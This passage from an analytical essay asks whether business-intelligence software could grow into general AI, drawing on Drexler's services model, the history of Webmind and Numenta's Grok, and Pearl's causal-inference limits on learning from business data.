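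If no existing service can handle a request, another service has to build a system that can. Drexler counts the whole arrangement as general intelligence because it can keep acquiring new abilities, even if no single service is general. His design therefore needs software that can do the analyst's job from the earlier hospital example, including for tasks unrelated to forecasting. In 2019 he acknowledged that automated searches for better AI models still needed people to define what to search through.

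A BI company could therefore add services for decades without reaching general intelligence, unless it also automated the work of developing them. Automating that work is close to what Tyler calls the core problem, and any software company could attempt it. BI companies have at best a small advantage, because they already choose columns and fit formulas.

Drexler's evidence that specialists can together be more capable comes mostly from human organisations. Companies do things that no individual could, because chemists, accountants and engineers learn and work in parallel. He also cites a Google translation system in which thousands of small networks, all built alike, came to specialise in different aspects of text during training. But those networks learned together from a single task, and products that different companies have trained on different data would be much harder to combine.

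Tomašev and colleagues give an example that is closer to BI. One AI agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth to analyse the trends by running code. The first agent then writes the summary. None of the agents could have produced the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues think a network of such agents could become a "patchwork AGI", especially if standard protocols make agents easy to connect, and that people might not notice at first.

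A team that can write financial reports would still fail the Oxford test. Even Tomašev and colleagues would require a network to solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They also point out that the agents may be copies of a single base model, in which case much of the team's ability would come from that model, as in the retailer's rental example.

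There is little evidence yet that combining agents works better than improving a single one. *Position* (2026), which argues for teams of agents as a path to AGI, concedes that nobody has proved them superior overall. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that adding agents brings diminishing returns, and about half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. In training, agents also tend to drift into working separately instead of dividing up the task. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) is more hopeful about a "society" of specialists, but only if they cover enough fields, settle their disagreements and pass structured information to one another. All this would probably be harder for ordinary BI programs than for language-model agents, because BI programs can't explain their results to each other in words.

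In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers joining on a much larger scale and asks whether the internet might one day "wake up". He suggests that a web-based system might have all the computing power and other resources it needed "save for one crucial ingredient", and become superintelligent when somebody added it (quoted on organism.earth's page *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). A large analytics firm could provide the computers, data and money. This would fit the sponsorship version, but the missing ingredient might well be general intelligence.

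Bostrom's discussion of organisations is more relevant to BI. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, describes the path as the gradual improvement of networks and organisations that link human minds with each other and with "various artifacts and bots". According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide, Bostrom thinks these networks and organisations become more capable through better communication, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of bringing information together. BI does the last of these for a firm, so this argument, unlike the one from money, depends on what the software is for. But the resulting intelligence belongs to the whole firm, including its staff. If a retailer's managers make excellent decisions because they have excellent reports, the retailer still does not own a machine that could replace them.

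When the reading group discussed this problem, one member thought that a team of people with better and better narrow AI had no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. If so, BI makes an organisation smarter only as fast as people improve the software, and the argument still needs a reason why that software would become general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully automated corporations could emerge from markets in AI services. But it assumes these corporations are made of agents that already have general intelligence, so it can't explain how BI software would acquire it.

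People may also stay in charge for a long time. Drexler expects competition to give machines control of fast decisions, such as financial trades, but he thinks senior managers will keep control of strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options instead, and managers usually have time to choose. Finding the best options takes about as much ability as choosing between them, so this need not limit the software's intelligence. But the software can lack information that the manager already has. If the manager of the Leeds shop has heard that a rival is about to open across the street, she can order fewer heaters, and the firm saves money without making its software more general.

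## What happened to companies that tried it?

Webmind Inc., a New York start-up that closed in April 2001, made the most direct attempt to pay for a general mind by selling it as business intelligence. Its founder, Ben Goertzel, was betting that one design could serve both purposes, and that the product would sell soon enough to fund the mind's development. Numenta, a Californian company, made a similar bet in 2012 with a forecasting service called Grok. The expert-system firms of the 1980s and IBM's Watson are looser comparisons, because their makers mostly had narrower aims.

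### A mind that lives in company data

Goertzel wrote the paper *WebMind*, subtitled "Self-Organizing, Network-Based Business Intelligence", in about 1998, when he was the company's chief technology officer. *WebMind* calls the system "the first unified computational mind" because it combined perception, memory, language and action in a single program, while earlier AI, according to the paper, worked on one of these at a time. The paper defines intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, a definition Goertzel later made into a formal measure. Webmind's built-in goal was to give good answers to questions. Its environment was the text and numbers on the internet and on company networks, and Goertzel did not claim that it understood anything beyond them.

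The system stores information in nodes. A node can stand for a news report, a column of figures, a word or a category the system has formed itself. A link between two nodes records how they are related, including details such as how strong or uncertain the relation is. Small programs called mobile agents travel through the network and link nodes that have related patterns. When a user asks a question, the system creates a node for it and sends out agents to connect it to other nodes. Activity then spreads along the links, and the most active nodes become the answer.

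Goertzel applies the same procedure to marketing. The system makes a node for each household in a census and links households that are similar in age, income or location. A firm then enters its best customers as a query and writes to the households that become most active.

In principle, this design solves a problem with the retailer's separate programs, where the fraud program could not use what the ordering program had learned about cold snaps. In Webmind, every process could follow a link that any other process had made. Goertzel also describes how the system, having learned from financial data what "big" means, could use reasoning to make sense of "a big upheaval in the Japanese government". Transferring knowledge between subjects in this way would make a BI product general, but he presents the example as an illustration and does not report a test.

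### From a news report to a trade

The company had thoroughly tested only one application, predicting financial markets. The idea came from Lisa Pazer, a co-founder and former Wall Street analyst, who had seen analysts who worked with numbers sit in one room while those who followed the news sat in another. She wanted a program that did both jobs. The paper explains how this worked in terms of nodes, and Goertzel and Pazer's patent, *Method of numerical times series prediction based on non-numerical time series*, gives the calculations.

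Suppose the program is trading the Dow Jones index. It creates a node for the index and another for the daily market news, arranged by date. It then looks for a concept whose appearances in the news help to predict the index. In the patent, the concept is a list of words, typically between one and ten. The program finds a good list with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. It starts with hundreds or thousands of random lists and combines pairs of them, so that "Asia, yen, Greenspan, Clinton, ruble" and "Syquest, Nasdaq, Russia, correction, rebound" might produce "Asia, Syquest, Nasdaq, Clinton, rebound". It also occasionally swaps a word at random.

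The program scores each list by counting how often the list's words appear in each day's news and calculating how closely the counts correlate with changes in the index. For example, if the words appear 7, 8, 0 and 15 times on four days when the index changes by 0, +5, −2 and +7 points, the correlation is about 0.9. The program discards the worst lists and repeats the process until the lists stop improving. The best list's daily counts become a "text indicator", which a trader can use like any other series of numbers.

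A second genetic algorithm builds the trading rules. One rule in the patent is to buy if a standard formula predicts a rise of more than 0.0014%, a common measure of recent prices is below 50.5, and the text indicator is above 0.86. The program starts with about 100 such rules, simulates trading with each one on past data, and breeds new rules from the most profitable. It then counts the chosen words in the morning paper, applies the winning rule before the market opens and, if the rule's conditions are met, buys and then sells after one session.

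The method in the patent requires very little intelligence, since any computer that can count words could run it. The word "Asia" adds one to the count whether the article reports the start of a financial crisis or the end of it. A system that understood the article might have made better trades.

### Were the predictions as good as they looked?

The paper reports these results, which it calls "dramatically successful":

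| Market | Correct without text | Correct with text | Yearly profit without text | Yearly profit with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 63.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 172.3% |
| Eurodollar futures | 53.5% | 81.3% | 22.9% | 134.4% |
| Yen futures | 59.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 118.3% |
| US Treasury-bond futures | 53.7% | 68.2% | 7.8% | 95.8% |
| Cocoa futures | 60.9% | 82.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |

The profits come from simulated trades over a year. The paper does not give dates or the number of trades, and it does not mention a held-out test period, which is a stretch of data the program never sees while learning.

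Goertzel says the accuracy figures are the percentage of predictions that got the market's direction right. Suppose there was one prediction on each of about 250 trading days. Coin tosses would be right on 125 days on average, with a standard deviation of √(250 × ½ × ½), or about 7.9 days. An accuracy of 90% would mean 225 correct days, 12.6 standard deviations above chance. Even the 68.2% for Treasury bonds would be 5.8 standard deviations above chance.

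Luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 12.6 standard deviations, so either the program had made an enormous discovery or, much more likely, something was wrong with the test. Banks employed people to read the same newspapers, and if the morning news reliably signalled a rise, they would buy at once and push the price up before Webmind's customers could profit. Two common mistakes can also produce such a result. One is to give the program articles that describe the price movement it is supposed to predict, which the patent's method avoids by using a newspaper printed before the market opens. The other is to measure accuracy on the same data that the program used to choose its words and rules, and neither document rules this out.

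Judging by the patent, the paper's "accuracy" is probably the share of trades that made money, and the system with text did not trade on most days. In the patent's test on yen futures, the conventional system made 61 trades, of which 36 (59.0%) were profitable. With the text indicator added, it made 12 trades over the same period, of which 10 (83.3%) were profitable. These percentages exactly match the paper's figures for the yen. In a trade-press report, Rogers describes the same pattern across five "optimized" models, which made far fewer trades while the share of winners rose from an average of 57% to about 84%. The Dow Jones figure of 90.0% could come from as few as ten trades, nine of them profitable.

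This makes the results easier to believe but also much weaker. A trader who tossed a coin would win at least 10 of 12 trades only 1.9% of the time, but the program tried many rules. If 100 worthless rules each made 12 trades at random, the chance that at least one would win 10 or more is 86%. Many of the rules would resemble each other, which lowers that chance, but the algorithm also breeds and tests new rules over many generations, which raises it. Without a held-out period, the yen result is about what one would expect from a program that had learned nothing.

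Later research gives some reason to doubt that the news predicts prices this well. In *Financial News Predicts Stock Market Volatility Better Than Close Price* (2018), Atkins, Niranjan and Gerding trained a program on Reuters news from the first half of each three-month period and tested it on the second half. It predicted the direction of prices 49% of the time, no better than chance, but predicted whether prices would become more or less volatile 56% of the time. They also criticise a well-known claim that Twitter messages predicted the Dow Jones with 86.7% accuracy. That figure came from the best of eight models, which was right on 13 days out of 15. Their own study used hourly data from 2011 and 2012, so it doesn't show that Pazer's idea couldn't have worked in 1998. *Integrating Genetic Algorithms and Text Learning for Financial Prediction* (2000), an academic workshop paper, found positive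 excess returns in some cases from a related method that used web bulletin boards.

Webmind's finances are further evidence against the claimed return of 172% a year. At that rate, a fund that reinvested its profits would have turned $1 million into about $20 million in three years. Yet around late 1998, the company more than once received money only a couple of hours before it had to pay its staff.

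### From seed money to closure

Goertzel tells the company's story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, an essay he published a week after the company closed in April 2001. Pazer's family provided the seed money in early 1998, enough for about three months. In the meantime, the company planned to "solve a simpler problem" by using pieces of the unfinished AI Engine (the general mind) to predict the markets. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* then attracted money from wealthy readers, a friend made a substantial loan, and a small venture-capital firm in Chicago invested in early 1999. One of the firm's partners told potential investors that it was the best "cocktail party investment" they would ever see, because they would have a good story to tell whether or not the machine worked.

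Customers were harder to find. Goertzel had expected people to beg for a better market predictor, but it proved almost impossible to convince anyone that it worked, because so many frauds and self-deceived experts were selling the same thing. Given the results above, potential customers had good reason to hesitate. Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS, became chief executive in April 1999, but even with his reputation and contacts, setting up one small fund took a long time.

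The market predictor also stopped depending on the AI Engine. Goertzel and his colleagues realised that a much simpler program could do the engine's part of the work, so they built one. Goertzel recalls in *Digital Intuition*, an overview of the project, that in 1998 they had assumed all their products would run directly on the engine. They gave up this plan when they saw how long the engine would take. Their next product, which sorted documents into categories, also ended up using fairly standard techniques and a few pieces of the engine's code. The engine still helped the search and classification products indirectly, by exporting rules about how words and concepts are related, which the products used to index documents.

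This counts against the integrated-design version, which needs customers to pay for the general design itself. Webmind's customers had particular jobs to do, and a small program did each of them well enough. So the engineers made their products easier to sell when they stopped running them on the general design that sales were supposed to fund.

One failed product shows how poorly a skill learned for one task could transfer to another. In early 1999 the company tried to use the market predictor to pick out the best messages from financial message boards. The program had learned which messages went with price movements, but not which ones were interesting. A hundred messages saying "Microsoft sucks" might help predict the share price, but nobody wanted to read them, so the company had to build the filter another way.

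Research and product work also competed for people and time. Goertzel says the researchers often changed direction when they hit an obstacle, which he thinks was good for the research but left the company short of parts it could sell. They explained poorly to the business staff what their code could do, and dozens of its abilities went unused. When the company sold its document classifier, engineers spent weeks or months helping the customer use it, and for a long time nobody thought to charge for this. He wishes he had asked for five years' funding at the start, as companies designing new chips sometimes do.

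Meanwhile, the expected completion date for the mind kept getting later. Rogers reported that Webmind would be ready for commercial use by the end of January. Intelligenesis (1999), a press release issued under the company's original name, promised version 1.0 by the end of that year. In March 2001, Goertzel predicted a program that could hold highly intelligent conversations in one to three years. In April, in *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) estimated that it would take 18 to 24 months if he could find the money. These dates don't all refer to the same milestone, since a commercial release need not hold a conversation. But the work was clearly taking much longer than planned, and the company had grown to 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil.

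### Was it the crash or the software?

Goertzel blames bad luck for much of Webmind Inc.'s failure. Internet shares collapsed in 2000 just as the company's sales were picking up, and most of the internet companies that had shown interest could no longer afford to buy anything. An overseas media company that had agreed to invest in the summer of 2000 pulled out after eight months of negotiation. According to a Webmind statement, the media company withdrew while the two sides were arranging the transfer of the money. Part of a replacement deal then fell through because of a scandal involving one of the investors. Goertzel thinks Webmind would have survived if the media company had paid.

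He may well be right about the company, but the AI Engine had serious problems that the crash did not cause. The first version to combine all its parts, finished at the start of 2001, had hundreds of settings that affected one another and was hundreds of times too slow to teach. Teaching was essential to the plan. *Artificial IQ* (Sherwood, 2000) reported that staff were going to raise the program more or less like a child. It would learn what moving house meant by comparing it to moving files between directories. By April 2001 this had not worked yet. Faster computers alone would not have rescued the project, because if their speed doubled every 18 months, a 100-fold gain would have taken about ten years.

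The engineers' better idea was to rewrite the most important part of the program in a faster language. One of them had just replaced the critical sections of its 750,000 lines of code with about 5,000 new lines, and Goertzel expected this and other changes to make the system several orders of magnitude faster. But Webmind ran out of money before they could teach the system. Its closure is therefore very weak evidence about whether the design would have become intelligent, because nobody got to try it properly. It is better evidence about the business plan, because after three years the company had large debts and small revenues, and investors had paid for nearly all the research. Many of them invested because they liked the idea of a thinking machine rather than because they wanted better data analysis.

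Goertzel points out that a company can survive slow research, citing Cycorp as an example. Its Cyc project has tried since 1984 to give a computer common sense by entering everyday knowledge in a formal language. In 2001 Cycorp had no thinking machine and no popular product, but it was still in business. This suggests that such a company can last if it finds patient funders, but it is little evidence that analytics customers would be as patient.

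Some parts of Webmind did better on their own. In June 2001 Goertzel was seeking investors for *Cognitive Bioscience*, a firm that would use the technology to analyse gene and protein data. His *Goertzel CV May 2021* lists later systems that predicted stocks and futures from the news. Kurdas (2010) reported in *Parsing the News for Quants*, drawing on a talk by Goertzel, that a growing number of hedge funds were using computer-screened news in their trading. Pazer's idea was apparently commercially sound but about ten years early, and it did not need general intelligence to work. Goertzel kept working on general intelligence through successor projects such as Novamente and OpenCog, but neither has come close to passing the Oxford test.

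### Numenta's Grok

Jeff Hawkins, who had made his fortune with the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in 2005. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a sceptical review of AI research, Kassan notes that newspapers across the United States reported the company's aim of reaching human-level AI through neuroscience. Hawkins believed that the brain's cortex works mainly by predicting what it will sense next. If he was right, a program that makes predictions from business data would be using the central mechanism of intelligence. This makes his case for a BI product stronger in one respect than Goertzel's. Grok, which Numenta introduced in 2012, applied Hawkins's theory directly, while Webmind's products used its AI Engine at most indirectly.

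A customer sent Grok a stream of records, such as a building's hourly electricity use, and Grok returned predictions for the next few hours. The software turned each reading into a long row of ones and zeros, so that similar readings shared many ones. It passed the row to a layer of simulated brain cells grouped in columns, with only about 2% of the columns active at a time. Which cells became active within a column depended on the previous readings, so the software could treat 40 kilowatts on Monday morning differently from 40 kilowatts on Sunday night. When one set of cells correctly predicted the next, the software strengthened the connections between them. It could therefore learn from every new record without an analyst refitting the formula.

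This saved one part of the analyst's work, but somebody still had to choose the data stream and decide what to do with the prediction. Although the learning method was general, each trained model was as narrow as the retailer's formula. A copy of Grok trained on electricity data from one building could not predict heater sales.

Numenta soon narrowed the product further, to spotting unusual behaviour in computer servers. In 2015 it licensed Grok to another firm, Avik Partners, which kept developing it for IT departments. That year Numenta also published a benchmark for detecting anomalies in streaming data, on which its own method came first. Numenta designed both the benchmark and the winning method, so the result is not very strong evidence, but the method was at least reasonably competitive at that task.

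Hawkins, meanwhile, became convinced that the cortex learns about objects largely through movement, as when a finger runs along the edge of a cup, and that thousands of small regions each build their own model of the object. He set this out in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, and Numenta later started an open-source project to build machines on the same principle. A stream of electricity readings has an order in time, but it contains no object to touch or view from another side. If Hawkins is right, Grok's customers could not have supplied the data his research needed next, no matter how many there were. This helps explain why Numenta's product and research separated, but it is not a general argument against learning from business data, because his theory is still unproven.

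### Expert systems and Watson

The expert-system firms of the 1980s had a better business than Webmind, at least for a few years. Companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold tools for turning a specialist's knowledge into rules. The program that applied the rules was general enough to diagnose an infection or a faulty pump, but each new task needed its own rules, so somebody had to interview another specialist. DEC's R1 saved the firm a lot of money, but it could only configure computer orders. It also needed constant maintenance, because its rules went out of date whenever DEC changed its products.

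The market shrank in the late 1980s. Teknowledge merged with a factory-automation company in 1989, and IntelliCorp moved into other kinds of business software. Most of these firms never promised a general mind, so their decline doesn't show that an attempt to build one failed. They are still relevant to the idea that business systems could broaden into general intelligence. They had paying customers, fast growth and years to broaden their programs, but each added rule mainly made a program better at its existing task. The most serious attempt to give such programs wider knowledge was Cyc, which began as a long-term research project rather than an improvement to an existing product.

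Watson went in the opposite direction, from a demonstration of broad knowledge to business software. In February 2011 it beat two champions at the quiz show "Jeopardy!", where the clues can be about almost anything. It searched a large collection of text for possible answers, scored each one with many separate tests, combined the scores into a confidence level and buzzed in if that level was high enough. It had learned how much weight to give each test by training on thousands of old clues with known answers. Few businesses have questions that resemble quiz clues, and fewer still have thousands of them with known answers for a system to learn from.

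IBM set up a business unit for Watson in 2014 and announced that it would invest more than $1 billion. The best-known disappointment was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which spent about $62 million on a system to advise cancer doctors and shelved it before using it with patients. University auditors criticised how the hospital had managed the contracts but explicitly did not judge the technology, so poor management may explain part of the failure. IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022.

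IBM also used the Watson name for a BI product, Watson Analytics, which launched in 2014 and let staff upload a table and type questions about it in ordinary English. It appears to have drawn more on IBM's existing statistics and reporting software than on the quiz machine, and IBM later merged it into its older BI product, Cognos. In 2023 IBM relaunched the brand as watsonx, a platform built around foundation models, which are trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. The new platform's greater generality came from a different line of research, not from the quiz machine or the analytics product.

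### How much weight can so few cases bear?

Only Webmind and Numenta really tried to sell a general design as data analysis. Neither produced a general mind, but two failures in two attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%. Showing that the route doesn't work would require a much longer list of attempts, and nobody seems to have compiled one. These two are easy to find because their founders wrote about them extensively. A company that tried this quietly and then settled for selling an ordinary forecasting tool would leave little trace.

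Goertzel's April 2001 article on the AI Engine reviews several projects that had once aimed at general intelligence without selling BI, including the computer maker Thinking Machines and Japan's Fifth Generation programme. He says they had all failed, given up or settled for something smaller. Goertzel was looking for investors and had a reason to be hard on his rivals, but none of these projects produced a general mind either. Webmind's failure is therefore poor evidence that BI was a worse place to start than a university or a government laboratory.

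The choice of cases also skews the answer, because all of them are companies that sold software to other businesses. A list that included High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind the AI developer DeepSeek, would give more support to the sponsorship version.

The details of the Webmind case are probably more useful than the number of failures. Goertzel wanted the engine to succeed, but he chose not to run his products on it because simpler programs were good enough. More money would have let his researchers continue for longer, but it would not have given customers who wanted to sort documents a reason to pay for general intelligence.

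## What do analytics systems lack?

More money would have kept Webmind going, but some researchers doubt that money alone could make analytics software general. They argue that its skills don't transfer, that business tables leave out most of what people know, and that records of past decisions can't show what a different decision would have caused. Software that only gives advice also learns little from the results. Firms can work around some of these limits fairly easily, but at least one follows from mathematics.

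### Skills that don't transfer

A simple way to forecast next week's heater sales is to look up sales for the same week last year. This often works well, because shoppers do much the same things every winter, and it requires no knowledge of heaters or shoppers. A hospital facing a new disease can't use this method, because it has no records of the disease from previous years.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) contrasts narrow AI with systems that can learn to solve problems their makers didn't prepare them for. Its preface quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who complained that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

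A narrow analytics system could still be a step towards general intelligence. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel accept this up to a point, but they argue that the best way to build one mental ability on its own is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. For example, a program that tried to work out why people buy heaters might need years of development before it could predict sales better than a simple forecast based on last year's figures. A firm that compared the two on accuracy during that time would discard the more promising one, even before considering the extra cost of a more general system.

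Their practical evidence comes from building Novamente, Webmind's successor. They found that they couldn't just connect modules based on different approaches to AI, and had to reinvent most of the ideas. This is one team's experience, and they admit that none of the approaches in the book had yet been very successful at producing general intelligence.

In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) applies the objection to almost everything in a BI system. He lists knowledge databases, expert systems, and search, regression and optimisation algorithms as specialisations, and contrasts them with the ability to learn anything. By his standard, a program with many skills isn't general unless it can acquire new ones by itself. Like Drexler, he accepts that breadth reduces performance, and he doubts that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have become champion if its designers had also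 made it direct air traffic. He still thinks developers should aim for general ability from the start and leave commercial performance for later. Voss was building such a prototype at his company, Adaptive A.I., so he had an interest in the conclusion.

He concedes that conventional research will eventually converge with work on general intelligence, but expects a "long, inefficient process" if nobody guides it. His argument is therefore about speed, and it doesn't rule out the broadening version.

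Voss's account of what a general system needs has held up poorly. He wanted a program that would learn continually by interacting with its surroundings, select its own data and reorganise its own structure. He complained about researchers' focus on back-propagation, the standard method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, and called work on language at that stage a "costly sideshow". Today's large language models are far more general than anything he or the analytics firms had built, yet most of their ability came from training fixed-structure networks by back-propagation on huge batches of text that people had collected.

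Voss could reply that the developers of language models wanted broad ability, as he recommended. But the main training task, predicting the next piece of text, looks as narrow as predicting next week's sales. The text, unlike a sales table, covered nearly everything that people write about.

### What nobody recorded

If each of the retailer's forty shops stocks 5,000 products, its table could gain 200,000 rows a day, all with the same five columns. None of those columns records that people buy heaters because they are cold, that a heater can set fire to a curtain, or that the shops close on Christmas Day.

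If someone replaces "Fan heater" with "Item 17" and "Leeds" with "Place 4" throughout the table, an ordinary forecasting formula will make the same predictions, because it only used the names to tell the rows apart. But the analyst will no longer know to ask about the weather. Similarly, Voss says that people improve a program's results when they select and format the data beforehand, but "this additional intelligence resides in the human, not the software".

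Gaps in a table can also mislead. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that most methods for handling missing data work only if the gaps occur at random. But shops are most likely to run out of heaters when demand is highest, so the missing sales come disproportionately from the busiest weeks. If the software fills the gaps with sales from an average week, it will underestimate demand. Pearl thinks the remedy is a model of why the data are missing, which in this case requires knowing how shops work.

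Some events have no past data for a system to learn from. SingKoo's *Towards Artificial General Intelligence in Enterprise* lists new tax laws, international sanctions and competitors with a new kind of business. The article promotes its author's own product, so it is weak evidence for the solution it recommends, but the problem is real. It also says that analysts generally test a model on a random sample of the rows. Those rows come from the same months as the training rows, so a model can pass the test and still fail as soon as conditions change. Leaving out the latest winter, as the retailer does, is a better test, but it can't prepare the formula for a law that nobody has passed before. A buyer who reads that the government will pay people to insulate their homes, however, can guess that heater sales will fall.

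One response is to enter this knowledge by hand, as the Cyc project does. Pennachin and Goertzel think the result might one day be useful to a general system, but that it barely begins to cover the changing knowledge a mind needs.

Language models have since learned a great deal of common knowledge from ordinary text, so the objection is strong against software that learns only from a firm's tables but much weaker against software that can also read text. Tabular foundation models, which train on many tables in advance, are at best a partial answer, because those tables may all omit the same obvious facts. Common knowledge from a rented language model also does not count towards the broadening version.

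### Why December makes high prices look good

Pearl's own objection concerns cause and effect, and adding more rows of data doesn't answer it. He sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is association, or how seeing one thing changes the probability of another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a program can learn this from sales data. Pearl writes association as *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that we see *x*.

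The next level is intervention, where someone changes *x* instead of observing it. Pearl's example is "What happens if we double the price?", and his notation is *P*(*y* | do(*x*)). The highest level is counterfactual and covers what would have happened if *x* had been different, given what actually happened. Pearl argues that questions at one level can't be answered using only information from a lower one. He puts nearly all the machine learning of 2018, including deep learning, at the lowest level because it works by fitting patterns in observed data.

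Suppose the Leeds shop has records for five 20-week winters, each with four December weeks. It normally charges £40 for a heater, but usually £45 in December.

| | Weeks at £40 | Average weekly sales at £40 | Weeks at £45 | Average weekly sales at £45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 5 | 40 | 15 | 36 |
| Other winter weeks | 75 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| All weeks | 80 | 17.5 | 20 | 30 |

The top two rows show that the shop sells four fewer heaters a week at the higher price, both in December and in the rest of the winter. Yet in the bottom row, average sales are 71% higher at £45, because three-quarters of the weeks at that price were in December, when more people want heaters. Since each heater costs the shop £25, weekly profit appears to rise from £262.50 to £600, and a program given only prices and sales would recommend charging £45 all winter.

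Pearl's correction is to give each season its real share of the winter, whatever the price was:

expected sales if we set the price = Σ (average sales at that price in each season × that season's share of all weeks)

December makes up 20% of the weeks, so the shop should expect 20.8 sales a week at £40 (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 16) and 16.8 at £45 (0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 12). The higher price still earns slightly more, £336 a week against £312, but the whole gain comes from December, when the shop mostly charges £45 already. In the other weeks, both prices earn £240 a week.

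The correction needs the season column. If the table lacks it, two explanations fit the data equally well. In one, December raises both prices and sales. In the other, the season doesn't matter, and customers buy more because they take a high price as a sign of quality. Charging £45 every week would reduce sales if the first explanation is right and increase them if the second is. A billion more rows would only make the estimates of the same two averages, 17.5 and 30, more precise. This is why *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the barrier as a mathematical impossibility that neither more data nor a larger model can overcome.

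Even with the season column, somebody has to assume that nothing else affects both price and sales. Pearl notes that the data can't confirm or refute the assumption in a case like this. If the manager charged £45 only in the coldest weeks of December, the cold would have raised sales, and the true loss would be more than four.

*Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) describes the same problem with air fares, which are high around holidays because demand is high. It solves this by finding something that changes the price but has no other effect on sales. For airlines, this could be the cost of fuel. For the heaters, suppose that a shipping surcharge raises the price by £2 and weekly sales then fall by 1.6. Each extra pound loses 0.8 sales, so a £5 increase would lose four. Fuel would be a bad choice for the heaters, because expensive gas makes people buy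 electric ones. The analyst has to know this already, because the sales table doesn't show it.

Such estimates are also difficult to check against past records. *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation* (2022) compares the fares recommended by two methods with those in an airline's records, and treats a large gap as a sign that a method is biased. This is sensible, but it assumes that the old fares were roughly right, so a program that had discovered a much better fare would also fail the check.

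### How far experiments reach

Firms can experiment instead of relying on old records. The retailer could pick 20 of its shops at random to charge £45 while the other 20 charge £40 in the same weeks. Because chance decides which shops charge more, the season and the manager's hunches can't distort the comparison. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* lists such trials, which companies call A/B tests, as a source of information about interventions. So a firm that runs experiments isn't limited to the lowest level by Pearl's argument.

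But experiments need a lot of customers. If average weekly sales vary between shops with a standard deviation of 6, the difference between two groups of 20 shops has a standard error of 6 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 1.9. A loss of four heaters a week would only just be distinguishable from chance. To detect a loss of 0.8 equally clearly, the retailer would need 25 times as many shops, or 1,000 in all. Online shops have a big advantage because they can vary an offer from one visitor to the next.

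An experiment also tests only what somebody thought to test. The retailer would learn the effect of £45 in its own shops that month, but the result may not hold after a rival opens across the street. Pearl warns that results carry over to new conditions only if we know what has changed, and that this again requires a causal model. Some decisions, such as whether to merge with a competitor, cannot be randomised.

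Analytics systems can't answer counterfactual questions from data alone, even when the data come from a perfect experiment. Suppose the retailer sends a coupon to 1,000 random customers, of whom 400 buy a heater, while 300 buy one in an equally large group without coupons. The coupon evidently produced about 100 extra sales, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the 400 would have bought a heater anyway. The number could be anything from 0 to 300. It is 300 if the coupon put nobody off, and 0 if it put off all 300 people who would otherwise have bought one and attracted 400 others. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) studies such ranges for cases where the data don't determine a single answer. Ruling out the absurd answer of zero takes some knowledge of people, and testing more customers would not help.

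### Giving advice and seeing the results

A decision-support system is further handicapped because a person makes the choice. Suppose the ordering software recommends 454 heaters for Leeds, but the buyer expects a mild winter and orders 350. All 350 sell by January. Nobody will find out how many of the other 104 would have sold, and unless someone saved the recommendation, the records won't show that the buyer and the software disagreed.

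Pearl remarks that children learn the effects of their actions by playing with things. Voss thinks a general system also has to act on the world so that it can explore and experiment, and he planned to test his in simulated worlds. After Webmind, Goertzel also turned to virtual worlds. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), he proposes a scenario in which human-level AI first arrives through programs that operate in these worlds, where they can act as often as needed.

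However, plenty of commercial software does act. Programs choose which advert to show a visitor, change air fares during the day and trade shares without human approval. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives multi-armed bandits as the typical kind of machine learning at Pearl's second level. A bandit program, named after a row of slot machines, tries several options, mostly repeats whichever has worked best, and occasionally tries the others in case one is better. If visitors click on one advert 2% of the time and on another 3% of the time, showing each advert 10,000 times is enough to tell with confidence which does better. A busy website can do that in an hour, while the heater buyer gets one result per winter.

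Trading is not a very convincing example, because a program that makes small trades learns little more from trading than from watching the market. Its orders hardly move the price, so it can work out what it would have earned from a trade it never made. The retailer can't test a new heater price this way.

So the objection applies to software that only advises, and firms can overcome it by letting the software act. What the software then learns depends on the choices it has. An advertising program picks from adverts that someone else wrote and finds out whether people click. It can do this a billion times without learning why they clicked, or anything useful in other fields, such as medicine. The software would learn more if it had more freedom, but mistakes can be expensive. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Most firms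 will therefore probably keep their software to a short list of permitted actions.

### An argument from the neural networks of 2010

Arguments from current limits can date quickly, as an exchange on the forum LessWrong shows. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), one user largely agreed with Goertzel that narrow AI is fundamentally different from research that might lead to thinking machines, but wasn't sure of having good evidence for it. The commenter suggested that many forms of narrow learning are mathematically incapable of doing much, and pointed to theorems that limit what various neural networks can recognise. The commenter added that support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible gap, have trouble learning anything but very simple statistical models, and that even then people have to decide which statistics are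 relevant.

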